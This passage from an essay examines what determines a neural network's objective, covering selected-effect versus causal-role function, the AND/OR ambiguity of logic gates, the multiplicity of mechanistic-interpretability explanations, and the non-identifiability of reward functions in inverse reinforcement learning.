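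As Shagrir notes, Burge and Egan both hold that the mathematical function and the steps that compute it could stay the same in a different environment. They also agree that what the states represent could change, which Segal denies. So the disagreement is mostly about representation and whether it belongs in the theory, rather than about which function is computed.

### Function from history and function from use

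Some philosophers doubt that differences outside a mechanism should matter to science. Fodor argued that scientists classify things by what they can cause. He imagined calling every particle in the universe an H-particle when his dime was heads up and a T-particle when it was tails up. Turning over the dime would reclassify every particle, but that should not matter to physicists. Egan replies that these categories are useless because they explain nothing new. But geologists usefully distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, and if animals exactly like pterodactyls evolved from other ancestors, biologists would count them as a new species.

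One of the two main accounts of biological function also depends on history. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a part's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In 1984 Ruth Millikan developed a related idea, *proper function*, in which a thing's function usually depends on what its predecessors did that caused them to be copied. Philosophers call these *selected-effect* accounts. They make sense of malfunction, since a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping if it exists because earlier hearts pumped. For a trained network, the corresponding function is whatever the weights did that led the training procedure to keep them.

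In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a different account, the *causal-role* account, in which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, whatever the part's history. This fits much research. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey worked out what the heart does for the circulation, long before anybody had a theory of natural selection. The account's weakness is that somebody has to choose the capacity. The heart's thumping helps doctors diagnose disease, so relative to that capacity, the thumping has a function too.

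The two accounts disagree about a transplanted Audex. Once a surgeon has connected it to a visual system, its causal-role function is to help the creature see. Its selected-effect function is still to process sounds, because processing sounds is why the original creature had an Audex. But if the surgeon chose it for what it would do in the visual system, then by Dennett's reasoning about the Pepsi-Cola franchise it would have a new function immediately.

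### A network that nobody trained

A computer filling in 3,960 weights at random could happen to produce exactly the weights of Pomerleau's steering network, though if each weight could take 256 values, the chance would be less than one in 10^9,500. This resembles Donald Davidson's Swampman, a perfect double of Davidson that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. In the same vehicle, the accidental network would steer as well as the original and swerve at the same bridge.

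On a selected-effect account, the accidental network has no function when it first appears, because no process kept its weights for what they did, so its swerve at the bridge would not be a malfunction. Millikan accepted a similar conclusion about people. In her view, an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or hopes. Many people find this hard to believe, since the double's heart would keep it alive just as well as anybody else's. Egan makes the more modest point that being adapted to an environment depends on having a certain history, and an accidental double would lack that history. On Cummins's account, the accidental network has the same function as the original if both are steering vehicles, but neither has that function while it sits unused on a disk.

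A deliberate copy, such as one that somebody types into a second computer, has no training objective either, but its weights are there because they worked in the first network. On Millikan's account, the copy can inherit a function from that success. Similarly, a newborn's heart is for pumping blood even though natural selection has never tested that particular heart. A network can therefore have a selected-effect function without having been trained.

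Even a full history may not show which function the original network had. Its training could hardly distinguish following the road from following the grass, and both functions explain equally well why training kept the weights. At the bridge, the network either malfunctioned, if its function was to follow the road, or worked properly in a place that had no grass, if its function was to follow the grass.

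### What changes in each sense of "objective"

The table assumes that the mechanism stays exactly the same.

| Sense of "objective" | Only the surroundings change | Only the history changes |
|---|---|---|
| Computed function | Stays the same, given an encoding | Stays the same, given an encoding |
| Represented goal | The internal state stays the same, but its target may change | The internal state stays the same, but its target may change |
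| Training objective | Stays the same | Can change |
| Served task | Can change at once on a causal-role account, but needs new selection on a selected-effect account | Can change on a selected-effect account, but not on a causal-role account |

Training objectives are the simplest case. One steering network might learn by copying a driver, while another might reach the same weights by being rewarded for staying on the road. The two networks would have the same mechanism but different training objectives, and using them in a new environment would not change the objectives they were trained on.

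Represented goals are harder. The delivery cart, for example, stores the location of a loading dock and steers towards it. If its owner ships it to a second warehouse with the same floor plan but a canteen in that spot, the stored record still brings it to the same point on the plan. Someone who reasons like Burge could say that the record represents the old dock, because it normally led to docks, and that the cart is now lost. Someone who reasons like Segal could say that the record has only ever represented a point on a floor plan, and that the cart has arrived. On a view like Egan's, the record and its effects are the same in both warehouses, and the right description of its target depends on what one is trying to explain.

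The thin description is enough to predict the cart's movements. Egan reports a similar example from the philosopher Brian Loar, in which someone finds a diary that might come from Earth or from Twin Earth. One entry says the water is too rough for swimming. A reader can understand why the writer stayed ashore without knowing which liquid was in the sea. Similarly, an engineer can predict where the cart will stop without knowing which warehouse it came from, but she can't say whether it has reached its goal until she has decided whether that goal is a dock or a point on the plan. Hubinger and colleagues' claim that a system's internal workings entirely determine its mesa-objective is therefore easiest to defend for thinly described goals, and open to dispute when the goal is a particular dock or a particular kind of thing in the world.

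## Whether a mechanism fixes the function it computes

We can say which function a mechanism computes only after someone supplies an *encoding*, the rule that says which physical states count as which symbols or quantities. With the encoding given, the function stays the same when the surroundings or the history change, which is why it has so far looked like the easiest kind of objective to read off a mechanism. But if a mechanism doesn't determine its own encoding, it may not determine even the "what" of Marr's top level, let alone the "why".

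### One gate, two functions

Digital computers consist largely of *logic gates*, small circuits that turn input voltages into an output voltage. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
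|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. Fresco and colleagues conclude that no fact about the gate alone determines which of the two functions it really computes.

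A few functions, such as NOT and a majority vote among three inputs, avoid the problem because swapping every 0 and 1 leaves them unchanged. They become rarer as the number of inputs grows, from one in 16 functions of three inputs to one in 65,536 functions of five. Even these functions avoid the problem only if the inputs and outputs use the same code. If high means 1 at the input of a NOT gate and 0 at its output, the gate's output bit always equals its input bit.

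The gate's mechanism still narrows the sixteen possible functions of two inputs to eight, or to two if all three wires share the same code. For example, the gate can't compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, whatever code is chosen for each wire. One row of the gate's table has a different output from the other three, while XOR's table has two rows with each output.

Some ambiguity would remain even if high voltage always meant 1. Shagrir describes a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low output, and every other combination gives a middle one. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes OR when the middle range means 1 and AND when it means 0.

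The same thing happens with continuous quantities. A device whose output voltage is the sum of its input voltages seems to add, but if the voltages stand for logarithms, it multiplies. Like a slide rule, it relies on the fact that adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product.

### Ways of choosing between AND and OR

One way to choose between AND and OR is to look at what the gate connects to. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, imagines a gate between two touch sensors and a robotic arm. The gate in the table also works in this example. If a touch sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves only when something touches both sensors, and AND explains its behaviour. If a touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, a touch on either sensor is enough, and OR explains it. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent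 determines which function the gate computes.

Egan disagrees in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, saying that the two cases differ causally in which voltages reach the gate, and that we can explain when the arm moves without mentioning representation. She seems right about the arm. But the sensors and their wiring are outside the gate, so her answer doesn't show that the gate's own mechanism is enough to fix the function it computes. If the mechanism includes the sensors and the arm, the choice between AND and OR hardly matters. "The arm moves if either sensor is touched" and "the arm stays still only if neither is touched" describe the same behaviour, although the first sounds like OR and the second like AND.

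Neuroscientists have faced a similar choice about a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. Signals about an object's size and speed meet in one part of the cell, where their effects add up. Over more than twenty years of studying this neuron, Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues found evidence that it compresses the speed signal logarithmically before the signals meet and roughly reverses the compression afterwards, so that the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues write that the parts before and after the meeting point "tap off" multiplication from a zone that also computes addition, and that other connections might tap off the addition.

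They also admit that the same argument can be repeated for the surrounding parts. If those parts have several readings, researchers can say what the zone computes only relative to some reading of its neighbours. Two of these philosophers later co-wrote *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf), which appeals where necessary to the functions a system has in its wider surroundings. On this view, the task a system serves helps determine the function it computes, so an investigator who doesn't know what the system is for may not know what it computes either.

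Joe Dewhurst avoids choosing between AND and OR by identifying a computation with the device's physical properties, such as its particular voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical gate and a hydraulic gate that behave in the same way would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. A less drastic option is to say only that the gate computes "either AND or OR". Fresco and colleagues think this tells us less than either answer alone and would have ended the locust research too early. Their complaint is fair for a neuron inside a locust, but "either AND or OR" seems to be all there is to say about a gate on a workbench with nothing attached.

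In Shagrir's own view, the mechanism determines more than the example of the arm suggests. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he holds that there is an entirely objective fact about which formal structures a system implements. He accepts, for instance, that an old vending machine implements a simple program for counting coins, but denies that it computes anything, because its states don't represent anything.

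### Whether everything computes everything

The gate has two main readings, but Hilary Putnam and John Searle claimed that almost every physical system implements every finite computation, as Shagrir (2012) recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a brain or a network from a description of what it computes.

Putnam's argument applies to a rock. Suppose the rock warms in the sun and passes through four different physical states in four minutes, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. If A means "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and B means "*s*₂ or *s*₄", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. With enough physical states, the same method works for any finite run of any program.

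David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's list of states matches only what actually happened. A system that implements a program must also make the right transitions in cases that didn't occur. If someone who pressed 5 on a calculator had pressed 7 instead, the calculator would have given the right answer for 7. Putnam's list doesn't include what the rock would have done if a cloud had passed over.

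Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak for some simple programs, since a system containing a clock and a dial could meet it. He therefore added that when a program's state has several parts, such as the digits in a memory, each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Together, these conditions rule out the rock as an implementation of any interesting program.

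They don't exclude either reading of the gate, because its table covers every combination of inputs. Whichever combination arrived, the gate would give the right answer for AND on one reading and for OR on the other. Shagrir argues more generally that even theories of implementation that block Putnam's and Searle's conclusion allow one system to implement several complex programs at once.

### One physical system as many computers

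Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a mathematical definition that includes cases that never occur. Let *f* describe how a physical system changes over time, and let *g* describe how an abstract computer does. An encoding *φ* assigns each state *y* of the abstract computer its own set of physical states, and the sets must not overlap. The physical system *emulates* the computer if, for every *y* and for all times *t* and *t*′,

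*f*(*t*, *t*′, *φ*(*y*)) ⊆ *φ*(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*)).

Under this definition, if a physical system starts in any state that stands for *y*, its physics must take it to a state that stands for whatever the abstract computer would have reached from *y*. The same system can meet this condition for more than one computer. Wolpert and Korbel ask for the set of all the computers that a system emulates, and they argue that this set is often infinite.

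They sketch a proof for systems that can act as a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The sketch considers only the starting and finishing states, though they say that it can be extended to their full definition. It goes as follows:

1. Under some encoding, the system has starting states for every program *p* and every item of data *x* on which that program eventually halts. From each one, it reaches a state that stands for the result, *p*(*x*).
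2. Choose one program, such as one that doubles numbers, and keep only the starting states that stand for this program and some data.
3. Relabel those states so that each stands for the data alone.
4. Under this new encoding, the system takes a number and doubles it.
5. The same steps work for any other program, so the system computes infinitely many functions.

The argument assumes that the system has infinitely many states, which no network on a real computer has. Wolpert and Korbel say that less powerful systems usually have many readings too, but this proof doesn't cover them. The new encodings also apply to different starting states, so the system doubles numbers when it starts in one set of states and squares them when it starts in another, much as a laptop does with two programs. This is less puzzling than the gate example, where AND and OR are both readings of the same voltages on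 the same occasion.

Wolpert and Korbel also point out that an encoding can do the computing. Someone could make a stone "solve" a hard timetabling problem by working out the timetable, scratching it on the stone and reading it back. To exclude such cases, they suggest allowing only encodings and decodings that a computer could carry out quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This restriction is sensible but doesn't help with the gate, because swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no computation.

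Nobody chose a brain's encoding in advance. Wolpert and Korbel note that neuroscientists sometimes deal with this by assuming that a brain is good at a particular task and inferring the computation from that task. They add that for most natural systems, nobody knows of a suitable task to assume.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers usually know what an artificial network's inputs and outputs stand for, but they may disagree about the steps in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out those steps from the network's weights and internal activity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual standards lead to a single explanation.

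They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. Several combinations of simpler gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they did so in two ways.

The first search began with *circuits*, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. The researchers kept every circuit that still computed XOR correctly on the test data after they removed the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each remaining unit as a logic gate that matched its activity. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all. They didn't count readings that merely swapped 0 and 1, so the gate's ambiguity doesn't account for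 the total.

The second search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that corresponded to each intermediate step. To test a match, the researchers ran the network on one input, replaced a unit's activity with its activity on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found a total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

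In further experiments, the researchers trained networks on various logic gates and varied the size of the hidden layers. As each layer grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

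These numbers concern the algorithm more than the computed function. In all 45,543 explanations, the first network computes XOR. Some of the rival explanations also differ less than the counts suggest. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, four formulas passed the algorithm-first test. Two of them use the same units and differ only in which level of activity counts as 1 inside the network. Two units in that network could each serve as "at least one input is 1", and an explanation that mentions one counts as a rival to an explanation that mentions the other, even though a full description could mention both.

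Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is needed. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Researchers who want a single answer could require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

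Their networks were tiny, but a study of language models suggests that the problem persists at larger sizes and that some of it comes from the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each model had to copy a pattern, producing D after seeing A B C D, some other words and then A B C again. The researchers used words of different frequencies and extracted circuits by removing connections that made little difference to the output. Five sets of words and three repetitions gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in all.

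In the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of similar frequency shared, on average, only about 38 per cent of their combined connections. But circuits extracted from rare words mostly worked on common ones, and vice versa. The researchers also took the connections that appeared for only one set of words and added them to a core shared by all the sets. In each model, adding these connections improved performance on the other sets by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the set they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

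The likely explanation is that the models contain redundant connections, and small differences in the data affect which ones the extraction method keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. The researchers did not look for differences between positions in the text or between finer features inside each component.

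Many circuits need not mean many mechanisms. But even a single mechanism may have more than one correct description as an algorithm, since Méloux and colleagues found many interpretations of a single circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. That seems better than presenting one circuit as the only one.

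### When designers fix the encoding

An engineer might reply that the gate's ambiguity doesn't matter for artificial networks, because their designers decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, as Pomerleau did for his steering network. Wolpert and Korbel call such machines *constructed computers*.

This reply removes nearly all the ambiguity about the mapping from inputs to outputs. Together, the designers' encoding and the weights determine how the network would steer for any image. But the encoding comes from the designers and the equipment, so a description of the network alone doesn't include it. Suppose somebody finds the weights without any documentation. If she reverses the left-to-right order of both the image and the steering directions, she will read a network that steers left on left-hand bends as one that steers right on right-hand bends. The weights fit both readings equally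 well, so she needs to know how the cables run to the camera and the steering gear to tell which is correct.

The designers' encoding does much less to determine what the units between input and output represent, because those units get their roles from training. Méloux and colleagues knew what their networks' inputs and outputs stood for, and they still found thousands of explanations. The encoding also doesn't specify the task. It defines a certain output as "turn slightly left", but not that the vehicle should stay on the road, or what reward function its behaviour might serve.

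Represented goals are among these intermediate states. The delivery cart's makers may have documented which signal turns which wheel, but if the cart learned to store the loading dock's position, nobody wrote down how. An engineer would have to find the stored position by changing internal states and watching where the cart went. If changing one state reliably sent the cart to a different spot, even when it started from many different places, that would be good evidence that the state represented the destination. She could learn this without knowing whether high activity in any given unit "really" meant 1 or 0.

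## Whether a known policy or program fixes a reward function

Suppose an engineer knows the encoding and therefore knows exactly which function a network computes. If the network controls something, such as a vehicle, that function is its *policy*, a full specification of what an agent does in every situation. The engineer may still not know what the network is optimising, which researchers usually express as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how desirable it is.

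A reward function can be an "objective" in more than one of the four senses. If the system stores the reward values and uses them to choose its actions, they are a represented goal. If a learning procedure used them to shape the system, they are the training objective. An investigator can also infer a reward function solely to summarise the system's behaviour, in which case nothing inside the system need correspond to it.

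### From behaviour back to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who watched an optimal controller could recover the costs it was minimising (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Economists ask similar questions about consumers and workers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The project's route recommendations were 16 to 24 per cent better on its measure of quality.

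Some ambiguities in the inferred reward are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same amount to all of them, as long as the agent can't change how many steps it gets. A reward of zero everywhere is a worse problem, because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid this, researchers often assume that agents are noisy and choose better actions more often, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it and *λ* is the amount of noise.

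Even then, different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the delivery cart reaches a junction where a left turn leads to the loading dock and a right turn to the canteen. One reward function gives 1 point for being at the dock. Another gives 0.9 points for turning left and nothing for reaching the dock. If the cart discounts rewards by 10 per cent for each step of delay, a left turn is worth 0.9 and a right turn nothing under both functions. With *λ* = 0.3, the cart turns left about 95 per cent of the time under either one.

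Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy *π*:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′).

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that the action then leads to state *s*′. The sum runs over possible next states. The discount factor *γ* is 0.9 for the cart. The investigator can choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state, and each set of choices divides an action's value differently between its immediate reward and its later consequences. In a warehouse with 100 locations and four possible moves at each, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities at each location add up to one, so the policy provides only 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 free choices.

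Setting every *v*(*s*) to zero leaves *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*), which rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this as a particularly simple member of the family. This reward function fits any noisy behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the ambiguity "a fact about the model", so a better estimation method won't remove it.

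Watching the agent in a different environment can help identify its reward function. If the owner rearranges the building so that the left turn leads to the canteen, a cart that optimises the reward for being at the dock will turn right, while one that optimises the reward for left turns will keep turning left. Changing the discount factor would also distinguish them. If *γ* fell to 0.5, the first cart would turn left only about 84 per cent of the time in the original building, and the second would still do so about 95 per cent. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or often just two discount factors, are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave an exact test for whether a pair of environments is different enough.

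Economists with data from only one environment often assume they know the reward for one action in every state, which removes the free choices. But Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly yet mispredict what people will do when conditions change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for situations the agent's policy never reaches can also vary without affecting the agent's behaviour.

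This ambiguity doesn't matter if every remaining candidate reward function would lead to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions each kind of data leaves open and which uses can tolerate that ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a unique answer is often unnecessary. Someone who wants a second cart for the same unchanged building doesn't need to know whether the first cart's reward is for turning left or for reaching the dock.

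A complete mechanism may not determine a network's reward function, even though it covers what the network would do with any input and so lets an investigator test it in as many simulated buildings as she likes. The results about multiple environments assume that the agent finds the best policy for each one, which a network with fixed weights may not do. If the cart still turns left in the rearranged building, its reward may be for turning left, or it may be for reaching the dock while the cart relies on an old map. The investigator can't decide between these without knowing what counts as a mistake.

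### Any reward fits any policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined this problem for people, who make systematic mistakes. They divided an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes any errors and biases the agent has. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. They assumed that the investigator already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

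Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let *p* be the planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because for any reward function, some planner would still produce everything the agent does.

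The theorem allows very odd descriptions, and the table applies four of them to a driver who takes a sensible route to the dock. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The fourth reverses the signs of a reasonable pair (*p*, *R*).

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | Ignores the reward and always produces *π* | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and drives to the dock anyway |
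| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else | She wants to make each turn for its own sake |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever *π* does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes each turn she makes and always picks the one she dislikes |
| (−*p*, −*R*) | Treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative | The negative of a reasonable reward | She wants to avoid the dock and is consistently wrong about how |

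The greedy pair in the second row is close to the reward *λ* log *π*, which also gives actions value only because the agent takes them.

People would dismiss these descriptions of a driver, but a machine trying to help her would need a reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly the machine could do if it knows only her policy. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

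### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
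2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this".
3. Therefore no pair that fits can be much simpler than the degenerate pairs.

This assumes a programming language in which those extra instructions are short. In a contrived enough language, the reasonable pair could have the shortest description.

The argument shows that the reasonable pair can't be much simpler than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that it is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because it has to specify every human bias. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant large number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational and that philosophers have looked for a simple account for thousands of years without success.

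These are good reasons to think the reasonable pair is complicated. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might well do so by storing what people want and how they go wrong. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones. Even so, simplicity would not be a reason to choose it over them, because someone could take the same short program, call all of it the planner and set the reward to zero. Simplicity is much less useful for deciding what to call a program's parts than for choosing between programs.

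The sign-reversed pair is even harder to exclude, since it differs from the reasonable one by only two minus signs, and maximising a reward isn't naturally simpler than minimising a cost. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has at least one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could still use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

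They conclude that investigators need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they presumably share such assumptions.

### From the policy to the program

The theorem is about policies, whereas a complete mechanism also includes the algorithm. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show why this might matter. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think her cards are good enough, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think from his manner that he has the better hand.

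Each version of Alice has its own program. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both programs call in this hand, for opposite reasons, but a reader of the code can see this only by relying on labels such as "P_win". Without the labels, the number in the first program could be a very bad estimate of the chance of losing, made by a player who wants to lose. Ruling that out would require comparing the number with how often such hands win, which is a fact about poker.

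The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of a human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't unless someone also had a way to turn a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* addresses the question by distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of a system's policy, meaning its output for every input. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm, with its modules and the connections between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes labels for what each module does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

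Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and many sets of labels can fit the same algorithm. In a diagram where beliefs and preferences both depend on observations and both feed the action selector, someone could swap the two labels without changing any arrows. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing between algorithms but not for choosing between labels. He thinks observation can give an investigator white-box knowledge at most.

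Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about what the labels mean. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every observation is unlikely to hold preferences. For people, another assumption could be that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He doesn't claim to know how many such assumptions would be enough.

### A program that picks the highest score

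A small program illustrates how much causal structure can determine about a reward function. Its table gives loading bay A a score of 7, bay B a score of 4 and bay C a score of 2. A loop looks up the scores of the open bays and sends the cart to the bay with the highest score. An engineer can change any score and see where the cart goes.

If she changes bay C's score from 2 to 9, the cart goes to C whenever C is open. So if the table is the reward function, the program isn't an indifferent planner, because an indifferent planner would ignore the change. The table doesn't contain *R*_π either, because *R*_π would assign 1 to the chosen bay and 0 to the others. The actual scores also determine where the cart goes when A is closed. With ten bays, ten scores would determine the choice for all 1,013 possible sets of two or more open bays, whereas *R*_π would need separate entries for each set.

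The causal structure therefore excludes both of these readings, as long as the table is the reward function and the loop is the planner. But someone could draw the boundary elsewhere, calling the table and the loop together "the planner" and saying that the reward is zero. Or, if the loop finishes by marking the winning bay 1 and the others 0, they could call everything up to that point "the reward function" and leave the planner only the trivial job of acting on the 1. *Learning human preferences* illustrates the first division with a diagram in which the action selector has absorbed nearly everything else. Neither description leads to a false prediction about the program, because both only rename its parts.

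Reversing the signs is also a relabelling. The engineer could say that a stored 7 stands for a reward of −7 and that the loop looks for the worst bay. This is like deciding that high voltage means 0 in a logic gate, and no experiment on the program would count against this reading. However, a represented goal is by definition something that a system's behaviour is steered *towards*, which excludes the reversed reading. This definition is reasonable, but it serves as one of Armstrong's assumptions because it was not discovered by examining the program.

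The program also doesn't determine whether the scores are preferences or beliefs. They could record how desirable each bay is, or estimate how many parcels are waiting there, with the cart always going to the bay with the highest estimate. The second reading would be more plausible if the scores changed whenever a lorry unloaded, but a table that never changes is consistent with both.

Commenters on Armstrong's post raised a different objection. One suggested that preferences might be some function of the program's variables that only onlookers compute, so no module could properly be labeled "preferences". Another agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, but thought a careful definition might still pick out a natural category. A third gave the example of a hockey match in which the teams change ends after the first period. An observer who describes the players as trying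 to score needs to change only one detail of that description, which goal each team is attacking.

The objection is right about some systems. A network that maps each image directly to a steering direction may contain nothing worth calling a preference, even if an observer finds it convenient to say that it prefers the middle of the road. The objection is much weaker for the program with the table, because the scores are in the machine and changing them redirects the cart whether or not anyone is there to interpret its behavior.

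### Deriving a reward from a network's dynamics

The problem can have a definite answer if the investigator fixes the planner in advance. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021) treated each neuron in a network as an agent that chooses whether to fire. They assumed that the neurons jointly maximise the average reward for the network's states minus a *coding cost*. This cost is *λ* times the total information that the neurons' responses carry about their inputs, including one another's activity.

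The reward here describes which states are useful for the network's function and is not a signal the network receives. It is therefore closest to a served task, or to a training objective if a known procedure did the optimising. Because the reward depends only on the network's state and external input, a reward for arriving somewhere can't be exchanged for a reward for the turn that led there, as it could be for the cart.

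In their model, one randomly chosen neuron updates at each step. For a network with no external input, the reward for a state *σ* is

*r*(*σ*) = *λ* Σᵢ log [*p*(*σ*ᵢ | *σ*₋ᵢ) / *p*(*σ*ᵢ)] + *C*,

where *C* is an arbitrary constant. For each neuron *i*, the formula compares how often the neuron is in its present state, given what all the others are doing, with how often it is in that state overall. A network state has a high reward if the neurons are in it much more often than their separate firing rates would suggest.

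The published formula starts with *nλ* instead of *λ*, where *n* is the number of neurons. This appears to be a slip, because the two equations that Chalk and colleagues combine to get the formula give *λ*. The slip has little effect on their results, because they don't know *λ* and set it to 1, and multiplying the reward and the coding cost by the same number doesn't change the best behaviour.

Two neurons are enough to check the constant. Suppose each fires half the time and their states match 90 per cent of the time. When the states match, the ratio for each neuron is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the formula gives 2*λ* ln 1.8, or about 1.18*λ*. When they differ, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives about −3.22*λ*. The value is therefore about 4.39*λ* higher when the states match than when they differ.

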